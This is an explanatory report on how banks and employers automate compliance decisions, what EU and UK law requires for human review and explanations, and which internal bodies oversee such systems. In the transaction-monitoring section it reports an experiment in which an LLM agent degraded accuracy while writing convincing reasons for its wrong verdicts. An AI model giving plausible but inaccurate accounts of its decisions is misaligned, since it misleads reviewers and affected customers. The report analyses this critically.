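# Supervising automated compliance decisions in companies: oversight bodies, records, security and human review

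## How automated compliance decisions are made

A compliance decision is one that a company makes to meet a legal duty or enforce its own rules. A bank makes one when it refuses a customer, delays a payment or reports a transfer to the authorities, and an employer makes one when it opens an investigation into a member of staff. Large companies face far more of these decisions than their employees could make by hand, so they use software for much of the work. Most of that software applies fixed rules or statistical models, and some companies now add AI systems that read a case and write a conclusion.

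The process is clearest in banking, because laws against money laundering require banks to check their customers' payments and report suspicious ones. The automated part of this work is called transaction monitoring, in which software checks payments for signs of money laundering or fraud.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose a customer sends £4,800 to an account they have never paid before. The bank's system first gathers the payment's amount, time and type, along with the two accounts and their balances. It usually adds some history, such as how often the customer moves sums of this size.

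A fraud detection model can also use data about links between accounts, such as how many different people have paid the recipient. Whether this helps depends on the crime. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, tested the idea on PaySim, a set of about 6.4 million simulated mobile-money transactions. The link data did not improve results across the whole test set. But in a staged fraud ring of several accounts, a model using simple counts of links found every transaction, while a model using only the details of each payment missed roughly a quarter.

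Next, the system checks the payment against its rules, or a model uses the data to calculate a score. If the payment breaks a rule or its score passes a threshold the bank has chosen, the system raises an alert, which marks the case as needing a decision. Otherwise, the payment goes through, and in most cases nobody looks at it again.

The alert then goes to a reviewer, who checks the automated decision against the account history and the customer's file, and may ask the customer what the payment was for. The reviewer closes many alerts at this stage, recording why the payment looks ordinary. If the payment still looks suspicious, the case goes to a senior officer, who decides whether to report it to the authorities (in Britain, the National Crime Agency). The report records a suspicion, so the bank does not have to prove a crime.

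Some systems also close alerts without human review, which is called automatic closure. A bank might allow this for alerts with low scores, or for a pattern that reviewers have dismissed many times. Companies often use case outcomes as training data, so the model learns which payments reviewers found suspicious, and those may differ from the payments that were illicit. If reviewers keep closing alerts about one kind of illicit payment, the model will learn not to flag it.

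### The same steps in other decisions

When a bank considers a new customer, it collects identity documents, an address, the source of income and, for a company, the names of its owners. An automated system uses these data to score the applicant's risk, and it raises an alert if the score is high or a document fails a check. A reviewer then accepts the applicant, refuses or asks for more evidence.

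Sanctions screening automatically compares customers and payments with official lists of sanctioned persons. Here the score measures how closely two names resemble each other. Spelling varies between languages and alphabets, so the system has to accept near matches. This means it also raises alerts on people who merely share a name with someone on the list. The reviewer compares dates of birth, nationalities and addresses to tell them apart. A sanctions check has to finish before the money moves, whereas a bank can search for money laundering overnight in payments that have already left.

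Staff monitoring systems check messages, trades or records of who opened which file. They may raise an alert when a message contains a forbidden phrase, or when an employee downloads far more than colleagues do. A compliance or personnel officer investigates, and the case is closed or leads to a warning or a disciplinary procedure.

With whistleblower reports, a person has already raised a concern. The software only assigns each report a subject and an urgency and sends it to a team. But if it sends a report of bribery to the queue for workplace complaints, the report may wait for weeks, and for the person who wrote it the effect is much the same as a refusal to investigate.

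### Rules, models and agents

A fixed rule is a condition that a person wrote down, such as "raise an alert on any cash deposit above £10,000". Anyone can check afterwards whether the system applied it correctly. However, the rule catches only what its writer had in mind, and a criminal who learns the limit can stay below it. PaySim's crude built-in rule flags 16 transactions, while 8,213 are fraudulent, so it finds at most about 0.2% of the fraudulent transactions. Real banks run many rules and adjust them, so this figure doesn't show how well their systems perform.

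A statistical model derives its criteria from past cases that people have labelled as fraudulent or legitimate. Sharma used a common type, gradient-boosted decision trees, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. The model produces a score, and a separate method estimates how much each piece of data raised or lowered it. Such a model can find combinations that no rule-writer would think of, but it can also pick up patterns that have nothing to do with fraud.

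In Sharma's early trials, the model reached a suspiciously high average precision of 0.998, where 1 would mean that it ranked every fraudulent transaction above every legitimate one. The change in the sender's balance matched the payment to within one unit of currency in 99.45% of fraudulent transactions, but in only 21.3% of legitimate ones. This difference was probably a quirk of the simulator, and the model had learned to use it. Sharma removed the sender's balances and started again. A bank's own data can contain similar quirks, left by an old computer system or labelling habit, and a high test score does not reveal them.

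In this setting, an AI agent is a large language model that investigates a single case. It chooses which evidence to fetch, reads it and returns a verdict with written reasons. Sharma's agent received only cases with scores in the middle range, where the scoring model was least sure. It could take a limited number of steps and had four sources of evidence: the details of the transaction, the score and the data that contributed most to it, the links of the accounts involved, and a comparison with earlier cases whose outcomes were known. A final set of rules compared the agent's verdict with the scoring model's and either settled the case automatically or passed it to a human.

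The agent made decisions less accurate. On a balanced sample of cases, it was right 65.0% of the time, compared with 71.7% for applying a threshold to the model's score. Where the two disagreed, the agent had mostly replaced a correct decision with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent explanation for each of these errors. The test covered only one agent working on simulated payments, and a stronger agent might well beat the threshold. The problem with explanations seems likely to remain even if the accuracy figures change, because a reviewer who reads only the agent's reasons has no obvious way to tell correct decisions from wrong ones.

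### Two kinds of error

A false positive is an alert on a case with no violation. A miss is a violation that the system did not flag, or that the system or a reviewer wrongly closed. The number of each that a bank should expect depends heavily on how rare violations are.

In an invented example, a bank handles 1,000,000 payments a month, of which 1,000 are illicit. Its system flags 80% of the illicit payments and 1% of the rest, and each flagged payment produces one alert.

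| | Illicit | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 9,990 | 10,790 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 989,010 | 989,210 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the system's 10,790 alerts, or 7.4%, concern an illicit payment, even though it classifies 99% of legitimate payments and 80% of illicit ones correctly. The other 9,990 alerts are false positives, because 1% of 999,000 legitimate payments is far more than 80% of 1,000 illicit ones. If a share *p* of payments is illicit, and the system flags a share *d* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). For half of this bank's alerts to be real, with detection still at 80%, the system could flag no more than about 0.08% of legitimate payments. The assumed share of illicit payments, 0.1%, is close to that in the PaySim simulation, where 0.129% of transactions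 are fraudulent.

The bank can move the threshold. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lower threshold catches 90% of illicit payments and flags 2% of the others. The bank then misses 100 illicit payments instead of 200, but it has 9,990 more false positives, or about a hundred for each additional illicit payment it catches. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much harm missed payments and false positives cause, and they harm different people.

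For the company, a false positive mainly takes up working time. Sharma cites an estimate by Nasdaq Verafin, which sells software for this work, that financial crime teams spend around 27% of their hours on false positives. A wrongly flagged customer waits for the money, answers questions about private matters, and may miss a rent payment or lose the account. Someone who shares a name with a sanctioned person can go through this repeatedly. An employee who was investigated may remain under suspicion after the case has closed.

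If the system fails to flag an illegal payment, the bank can be fined, particularly if a regulator concludes that its controls were weak. If the payment was fraudulent, the victim loses the money. If it laundered the proceeds of another crime, the people harmed are often not the bank's customers, and they will never know that an alert could have helped them.

False positives are also easier for the company to see than misses. Reviewers find false positives during their normal work, so a bank can count them every month. It learns of a miss only if something else reveals it, such as a complaint or a police inquiry. The figure of 200 is exact only because the example is invented. It is also a minimum, because reviewers may wrongly close real alerts. If they did this with 5% of the 800 real alerts, there would be 40 more misses, which the bank's records would show as false positives.

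### How far firms have automated

The best recent evidence on automation in finance comes from a UK survey that the Bank of England runs jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms. They published the fourth edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded, including banks, insurers and investment firms, and 86% of them were using AI. Only 105 firms completed the full survey, which had the detailed questions about agents.

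Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents. The survey grouped agents by how much they may do alone, and the shares overlap because one firm can use several kinds. Agents that support a human decision were in use at 80% of firms, and agents that carry out actions within predefined rules at 46%. Agents with conditional autonomy, which need human approval for certain actions, were in use at 22%. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy, which can initiate and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement.

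The definitions do not support reading the 2% as the share of firms in which AI decides without a human. An agent that closes every alert below a certain score, under a rule the bank has approved, would seem to belong with the 46%, although no person sees the individual case. The figures probably also leave out fixed rules that close alerts, since a fixed rule is hardly an AI agent.

Differences in definition may also explain much of the gap between this survey and a June 2026 report by the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit. According to Banking Dive, 62% of the financial firms in that study had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms, or about 58% of all the firms, gave them autonomy. The two results are closer if "autonomy" includes acting within set rules.

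No more than 9% of firms in the survey used agents, or planned to within the coming year, for the sensitive tasks of executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. The FCA's *The Mills Review*, from July 2026, describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them, but the survey suggests that most British firms had not yet done so where the action directly affects a customer's money.

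Change over time is harder to measure. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reported that 75% of firms used AI, based on 118 respondents, but the regulators warn that the samples and scope differ between editions. The 2024 edition also gives a figure of 2% for fully autonomous decision-making, but this is a share of AI uses, while the 2026 figure is a share of firms, so the two don't show whether the practice has become more common.

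Firms' growing reliance on outside suppliers for important AI systems bears directly on supervision. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that suppliers now provide 53% of the systems that firms rate high for materiality (roughly, how much depends on the system), up from 35% in 2024. Firms know these products less well. While 77% of respondents claimed deep knowledge of the AI systems they had built themselves, 24% claimed it for those they had bought, and 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts.

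### What supervision has to settle

In the invented bank, whoever sets the threshold affects more cases than any reviewer does. Moving the threshold added 9,990 false positives a month and removed 100 misses, and nobody had to open a file to do it. A company therefore has to decide who may intervene in one customer's case, who may change the threshold, and who may decide whether to use the system at all. A supervisory body is a person, function or committee inside the company with authority to question, change or stop the system.

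A supervisory body can do little with its authority if it lacks information. If it sees only the number of alerts and the share that reviewers closed, it cannot tell what the system missed. If the system came from a supplier, the body may also not know why the score rose. Sharma's agent shows the risk of accepting a fluent explanation in place of evidence about results.

Companies must also choose which cases a human reviews. The law requires human review for certain decisions, and the cost of reviewers' time limits how many others they can check. Alerts and cases in which the model's confidence is low are obvious candidates, but reviewing alerts, however carefully, will not find the 200 illicit payments that the system never flagged. Those are among the 989,210 payments it let through, or about one in 4,900.

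## Which decisions need a human, and what the affected person must be told

European law lets a company automate most of the steps that lead to a compliance decision, but it requires a person for some of the decisions themselves. A bank in the European Union (EU) must follow a regulation on money laundering, the general data protection law and, for some of its systems, the AI Act. Most employers and ride-hailing platforms are outside the money laundering rules, so only the other two laws apply to them. Britain shared the EU's data protection rule until February 2026, when a looser one replaced it.

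### The money laundering regulation

The most specific rule is Article 76(5) of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024), the Anti-Money Laundering Regulation. It applies from 10 July 2027 to banks, other financial firms and certain businesses that attract money launderers, such as crypto-asset services and dealers in precious metals. These companies may use automated processes or AI systems to make decisions if they limit the data they process, involve a person in certain decisions and let the customer ask for reasons.

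The system may use only data that the company obtained through customer due diligence, which checks who customers are, who owns them if they are companies, where their money comes from and how they use their accounts. It may therefore use identity documents and payment history, but not browsing data that the marketing department bought.

It is harder to say whether automated decisions may use information from other banks. The regulation allows banks to form partnerships to share facts about high-risk customers, but in a separate chapter. On a strict reading, automated decisions therefore cannot use these facts until the bank has checked them itself. The conditions for the partnerships fit that reading. A bank may not refuse a customer based on another bank's information without assessing it, and it may share AI-generated information only if the process that produced it had adequate human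 oversight.

For certain decisions the regulation requires meaningful human intervention. This usually means review by a person with the information, time, competence and authority to change the decision. The regulation has no definition of its own, only a purpose, which is to ensure that the decision is accurate and appropriate. The requirement covers any decision:

- to start a business relationship with a customer, or to refuse to start or continue one;
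- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, which is one outside a lasting relationship, such as a transfer by someone without an account;
- to increase or reduce the due diligence checks on a customer.

The list includes acceptances as well as refusals. Read literally, it means that a banking app can no longer open an account without human review, even when nothing about the applicant looks unusual. An online bank that opens 2,000 accounts a day would need about 24 full-time reviewers to spend just five minutes on each application.

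The article's wording suggests that a person must intervene in each decision it covers. The intervention has to ensure the accuracy of "such a decision", which suggests each individual case, and customers already have a separate right to challenge decisions. A bank might argue that a decision is "subject to" human intervention if a person is able to step in, for instance by checking samples or handling complaints. Until a court or the EU's new anti-money-laundering authority settles the point, it is safer to plan for human intervention in each decision.

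The entry on due diligence could also surprise banks. If a bank recalculates its customers' risk scores every night and a new score moves someone from ordinary to enhanced checks, a human has to take part in that change. The same applies if a later score moves the customer back.

Customers may also obtain an explanation of a decision and challenge it. This right covers every automated decision under the article, including those that do not require human intervention. The only exception is for reports of suspicion.

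### What the list leaves out

Most payments are not on the list of decisions that need a human. Someone who sends €4,800 from their own account has a lasting relationship with the bank, so the payment is not an occasional transaction, and Article 76(5) lets software stop it without a person reviewing the case. If the same person took the same sum to a money transfer shop, a refusal would require human intervention. The difference makes little sense from the customer's side, but it fits the way banks work, since they have to clear very large numbers of ordinary payments in seconds.

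A bank that knows or suspects that a transaction involves the proceeds of crime must hold the transaction until it has reported it to the financial intelligence unit, the national authority that receives such reports. If the bank hears nothing to the contrary within three working days, it may assess the risks and make the payment. If it cannot stop the payment, or if stopping it would hamper the pursuit of the people behind it, the bank may carry out the transaction and inform the authority immediately afterwards.

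The decision to report a customer is also missing from the list. The company's compliance officer must send the report, but the regulation does not require the officer to reassess the case. Under Article 76(5) alone, software could find the payment, judge it suspicious and draft the report. Customers are least able to defend themselves against this decision, because the bank will not tell them about it.

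Software may also raise, rank and close alerts. Article 76(5) does not restrict automatic closure or set conditions on who chooses the alert threshold. But the bank must still assess transactions against every relevant fact it knows and report promptly whenever it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, so a system that wrongly closes alerts can put the bank in breach.

### Solely automated decisions under the GDPR

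The main safeguard for decisions not on the list, and for all decisions until July 2027, is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied in every sector since May 2018. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea behind it to a 1978 French law that barred courts from assessing human behaviour by automated processing alone.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a company makes a decision about a person solely by automated processing and the decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way. Closing an account has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The GDPR includes the automatic refusal of an online credit application among its examples of a similarly significant effect. A one-hour delay to a payment would hardly count, but a three-week hold that causes a bank's customer to miss the rent probably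 would.

A company may take such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. The EU's data protection authorities read this as a prohibition with exceptions, so a company must comply even if nobody complains. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must also let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to special categories of data, such as health or ethnicity.

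If a bank can show that an automatic refusal was necessary for entering into a contract, Article 22 allows it to refuse first and provide a human reviewer to applicants who ask for one. From July 2027, the money laundering regulation requires a person to take part in the refusal itself. That should help people who don't know their rights. In a survey of 1,480 Dutch residents, described by PPC Land (2026), nearly two in five were unaware that they could ask for human intervention.

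The Court of Justice of the European Union has extended Article 22 to companies that only supply a score. In a December 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (case C-634/21), the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank or landlord receiving the score "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the bureau could have argued that it had only supplied a number, and the bank that its own staff had decided.

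The reasoning seems to apply beyond credit. A firm that sells money laundering risk scores is in much the same position as SCHUFA if its clients turn away nearly everyone above a certain score. A client bank will struggle to explain a refusal unless its contract gives it access to the firm's scoring method.

In February 2025, the court ruled on what companies must explain, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and the court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. A mathematical formula or a description of every step in the algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. A company that considers the information a trade secret must submit it to the data protection authority or a court rather than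 refuse to answer. Three months later, an Austrian court applied the ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

Article 22 of the GDPR has kept its wording so far, though the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), an association of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a compromise draft among the member states later dropped the change. The member states agreed their position on the whole package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the Parliament and the Commission were to follow (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The changes to the GDPR were still only plans on 17 November (Turki, *Geplante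 Änderungen der DSGVO*, 2026), so a company designing its procedures now should work from the existing text.

### When a review counts as human

Article 22 covers only decisions that are solely automated, so a company can try to avoid it by having an employee look at each case. Whether this works depends on what the employee does. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the question in April 2023, in a case four drivers brought against Uber. The company had accused them of fraud and deactivated their accounts, so they lost their income from the platform. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, adds that Uber described the decisions as final.

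Uber argued that its staff had been involved. The court found that this involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by the AI Incident Database, and treated the decisions on three of the drivers as solely automated. Uber had not given those three a chance to give their side.

The remaining driver lost on this point. Nobody disputed that Uber had held a personal interview with him before deactivating his account, and according to BDK Advokati, the court considered this enough to make real human intervention plausible. An interview lets the reviewer learn facts that the system did not have. But this is a modest test, and a company might pass it even if the interviewer had no power to overturn the accusation.

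The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), set a higher standard in guidance from July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, human assessors have to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm did not use. A reviewer who sees only the alert and the data behind it could not meet that standard, however much time the company allowed.

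In August 2026 the AP fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver deactivations between 2018 and 2022. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's system automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and removed them permanently if their ratings stayed low. The AP classed these decisions as fully automated and found that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The investigation began with complaints from 171 French drivers.

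Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that the fine equals about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, a little under half of the legal maximum. Uber has stopped the practice and has appealed, so the courts may still reduce or annul the fine. Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said that a human should have reviewed the decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). If the courts agree, a platform that deactivates drivers automatically and hears their complaints afterwards could still be fined.

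A newer law may make the argument about symbolic review less important for platforms. The EU's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to suspend or terminate a worker's account, and it gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write this into national law.

### The British alternative

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes a shift from a general prohibition to a more permissive framework built on safeguards. The change is not retroactive, so the old rule still governs a decision made in January 2026.

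The new articles cover the same kind of decision, one that has a legal or similarly significant effect and is made without meaningful human involvement. A company no longer needs one of the three exceptions to make such a decision, but it must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest it, and provide human intervention if they want it.

The rules remain strict for special categories of data, a contrast that Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* also draws. This could affect ordinary checks. When a bank uses software to compare an applicant's selfie with a passport photograph, it processes biometric data to identify someone, and biometric data used this way are a special category. If the bank refuses the application based on that comparison, it may need explicit consent or another specific legal ground, even though the rest of the application concerns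 only income and address.

British companies still lack final guidance on automated decision-making. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the data protection regulator, published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, according to the UK government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Commission's report on online advertising of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still lists the guidance as forthcoming. Companies can use the draft to plan, but the regulator could still change its view of what makes human involvement meaningful.

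A bank with customers in London and Paris will soon need two procedures for refusing applicants. In London, software may refuse an applicant, and a person has to review the case only if the applicant objects. In Paris, from July 2027, a person has to take part before the bank refuses. The British procedure needs far fewer reviewers, but it leaves errors uncorrected when applicants do not object, perhaps because the notice was unclear or another bank was willing to open an account.

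### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, and most systems for detecting financial crime are outside that class. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. In banking, the main one is assessing individuals' creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and this entry excludes AI systems that detect financial fraud.

Sanctions screening and transaction monitoring for money laundering are not on the list, so they do not need the exception. But a system's use matters more than its name, so the entry on credit could apply if a bank fed its money laundering risk scores into lending decisions. Systems that only follow simple, fixed rules written by a person are generally outside the Act, because its definition of an AI system requires some ability to infer outputs from data.

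By contrast, Annex III does include AI systems that companies use to decide on promotion or dismissal, to allocate tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or to monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work. The fraud exception is part of the entry on credit and does not apply to this one. A model that monitors employees for fraud is therefore probably high-risk, even though a similar model that searches customers' payments for fraud is not. The employment entry covers work-related relationships in general, so it probably also covers automated deactivation of platform drivers.

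Some systems on the list can be exempt from the high-risk class because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. Software that only sorts whistleblower reports by subject might qualify. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

Article 14 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or puts it on the market, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. Those people must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite evidence against it.

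Article 26 requires the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The company must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system's performance, keep its logs, and suspend its use if it appears to present a serious risk. Employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before they start using a high-risk system at work. Companies must also tell people when a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about them.

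An employer could comply with Article 14 of the EU AI Act without having a person approve each decision, by having trained staff who supervise the system as a whole and can overrule it. Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to each dismissal that the software decided alone. The money laundering regulation goes further and requires human intervention in every decision on its list.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to Steptoe's *The European Commission published its proposed reform of the EU data protection*. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including staff monitoring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.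 The amendment left the Act's main provisions in place, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), so employers have more time but will still have to comply.

### General and individual explanations

The AP published draft guidance in April 2026 on explaining decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which are made without meaningful human involvement. The guidance distinguishes between general and individual explanations.

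A company must always make a general explanation available, and usually gives it before any decision, for instance in a privacy statement. The explanation covers the company's use of automated decision-making, the logic involved and the likely consequences. A bank might state that it scores applicants on income, address history and the origin of their money, and that it refuses those who score above a certain level.

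A company must give a person an individual explanation when they ask for access to their data or use their right to contest a decision. According to PPC Land, the explanation must contain the personal data used as factors, the connection between that data and the outcome, and the essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor. The company has one month to respond. If the case is complex, it can take up to two more months, as long as it announces the delay within the first month.

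The company has to explain the decision in plain language. The AP gives the example of a letter that refuses a loan because the applicant "scored high on FEAT_1_V.0.1". It prefers a letter stating that the company rejected the application and that the amount requested had the greatest influence on the decision. An Amsterdam court has criticised vague words such as "may" and "possibly" because the reader cannot tell from them what the company did.

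One case in the draft shows how much an individual explanation can matter. A man in Finland asked why a lender had automatically rejected him and learned that he would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a native Swedish speaker. A general statement that the lender used demographic factors would hardly have given him grounds for a complaint.

How easily a company can provide such an explanation depends on the system. With a short list of rules or a small decision tree, an employee can follow each step from the data to the result. With larger models, the company needs additional techniques. Some estimate how much each piece of data contributed to the score. Others give counterfactuals, which are hypothetical changes that would have led to a different outcome, such as a smaller loan or a longer time at the same address.

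The AP has doubts about both. It cites a study which found that no available technique explains a decision completely enough for the affected person to check it, so companies may have to add context. It knows of no adequate technique for the most opaque models. A company that wants to use such a model must find out before deploying it whether it can meet its duty to explain decisions.

The draft also rules out asking a large language model to explain its own decision, because the model cannot inspect its parameters or training and can only produce a plausible justification for its answer. Sharma's agent wrote such justifications for its wrong verdicts. If a bank pasted one into a letter, the customer would receive an explanation that might have little to do with how the system reached its result.

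Once a person has genuinely reviewed a decision, Article 22 no longer applies, and the customer's right to an explanation must come from another provision. Article 76(5) will give bank customers this right from July 2027. For employees, Article 86 of the AI Act covers significant decisions based on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person made the final choice. The employee can ask what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. According to a consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), this right starts on 2 August 2026. Since it depends on the high-risk class, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

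### Secrets, evasion and suspects

Protecting trade secrets is the most familiar reason companies have for limiting what they explain. According to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, the court did not accept this as a reason to withhold information that drivers needed to understand Uber's decisions. The AP's draft is slightly more lenient, allowing a shorter explanation when a company has a genuine intellectual property interest. The company must still give an explanation, and a general appeal to economic interests is not enough to justify shortening it.

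The risk of manipulation is a stronger reason to limit an explanation in compliance than in most fields. If a bank tells a customer that a payment would have gone through at €2,900, fraudsters who receive the same letter learn this too. The AP accepts this reason where the risk is concrete and demonstrable. Even then, the company must explain as much as it can, state that it has limited the explanation and why, and mention the right to complain to the AP and to go to court. A bank could name the unusual size of the payment as the main factor without revealing the threshold.

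A company can tell a customer least when it suspects money laundering. Article 73 of the money laundering regulation forbids it to reveal to the customer that it has reported a suspicion or will do so. It also may not reveal that it has assessed the customer's transactions for signs of money laundering, or that an analysis of possible money laundering is under way or may follow. A launderer who learned any of this could move the money before the authorities acted.

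The disclosure ban in Article 73 is wider than the exception in Article 76(5), which removes the right to an explanation only in relation to a report. Suppose a bank closes an account after its monitoring system flagged several transfers and a reviewer found them suspicious. If the customer asks why, the true answer would reveal that assessment. If a missing document also contributed, the bank can mention that. If suspicion was the only reason, the bank can say almost nothing informative without breaking Article 73.

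The AP's remedy for limited explanations does not work here either, because a letter saying that the bank has withheld its reasons to protect an investigation would itself warn the customer. The GDPR allows EU and national laws to restrict people's rights to protect criminal investigations, which gives a bank a defence for staying silent. A bank could use the same neutral wording whenever it closes an account and cannot give full reasons, whether because of fraud controls or a suspicion, so that a customer could infer little from the letter. But innocent customers would receive the same letter and have almost nothing to challenge.

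### Four decisions under EU law

The table applies where software recommends or makes the decision and the affected person is an individual. National employment and banking laws may add duties.

| Decision | Human role | Explanation owed |
|---|---|---|
| Account refusal | From 10 July 2027, meaningful human intervention in every refusal. Until then, the GDPR allows a solely automated refusal only under one of its exceptions, in most cases with human review on request. | The reasons for the refusal and a way to challenge it, without revealing any suspicion report or money laundering analysis. |
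| Payment block | For an account holder, none under the money laundering regulation. The GDPR's limits apply if software alone blocks the payment and the effect is significant. For an occasional transaction, meaningful human intervention from 10 July 2027. | From 10 July 2027, an explanation and a way to challenge the block. The bank may withhold details that would help fraudsters and must not reveal a suspicion. |
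| Suspicion report | The compliance officer must transmit the report. Article 76(5) does not require human intervention in the decision to report. | None. The company must not tell the customer about the report. |
| Staff dismissal | Under the GDPR, genuine human review before the dismissal, unless an exception applies. From 2 December 2027, trained people with authority must also oversee any high-risk AI system involved. | If the decision was solely automated, the logic involved and how it applied to the employee. If a high-risk AI system contributed, its role and the main elements of the decision, in practice probably from 2 December 2027. |

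## The bodies that supervise the system and the powers they need

Large companies divide authority over an automated decision system among several bodies. A bank typically has seven: a compliance function, a data protection officer, a team that validates models, a committee drawn from several departments, a senior manager who is personally accountable, the board, and internal audit. The law requires some of these, and banks created the others as the need arose, so their powers overlap and leave gaps.

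Banks usually arrange their supervisory bodies in three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that runs the system and answers for its results. The second, mainly compliance and risk management, sets limits and tests whether the business unit keeps to them. The third, internal audit, checks the work of the other two. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, applies this scheme to AI in its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It adds that the people who test and audit a system must be separate from those who develop it.

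### A proposal to close alerts automatically

The system at the invented bank raises 10,790 alerts a month. Suppose the head of the alert team wants it to close the 4,000 with the lowest scores by itself. Reviewers now spend about 15 minutes on each of these, or 1,000 hours a month, and close 99.8% of them. They pass the other 8 to a senior officer as suspicious, but under the proposal nobody would see them.

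Each body in the table deals with this proposal at some point. Titles and reporting lines vary between companies.

| Body | What it receives | What it may decide | Whom it reports to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance function | Alert figures, complaints, proposed changes to controls | Whether a change meets the bank's legal duties; whether to report a suspicion | The accountable senior manager, with direct access to the board |
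| Data protection officer | Impact assessments, complaints about personal data | Nothing binding, but management must hear the advice | The highest level of management |
| Model validators | The model's design, data and test results | Whether the model suits a stated use, and on what conditions | Usually the chief risk officer |
| AI committee | The proposal and the other bodies' opinions on it | Approval, refusal or conditions, within limits the board has set | The accountable senior manager or a board committee |
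| Accountable senior manager | The committee's decision, results, incidents | Whether to accept the remaining risk; staff and money | The chief executive and the board |
| Board | Regular reports on results, failures and audit findings | Which uses to forbid, how much risk to take, the overall budget | Shareholders; it also answers to regulators |
| Internal audit | Any file or system it asks for | What to examine and how serious a finding is | The board's audit committee |

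Listing a body in this table achieves little unless it has the power to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no way to do so. A supervisory body needs to be able to read the system's data without the permission of the team that runs it, get written answers to its questions by a fixed date, block changes or attach conditions to them, and take disputes to the board. Some bodies also need the power to halt the system.

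### Compliance and data protection

The compliance function reviews the proposal first to determine whether it is lawful. EU law allows automatic closure, but the bank must still report suspicions, so the compliance officer cannot accept the closure of 8 suspicious alerts a month just because they are only 0.2% of the total. In this example, the officer asks the validators to find out what those alerts have in common. The officer also excludes all sanctions alerts from the proposal, because wrongly closing even one could allow money to reach a sanctioned person.

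From July 2027, Article 11 of the European Union's money laundering regulation will require a bank to make one member of its management body, called the compliance manager, responsible for compliance with the regulation. The bank must also appoint a sufficiently senior compliance officer, who runs the controls from day to day and reports suspicions to the authorities. The officer can go directly to the management body, and the bank must protect the officer from retaliation and commercial pressure.

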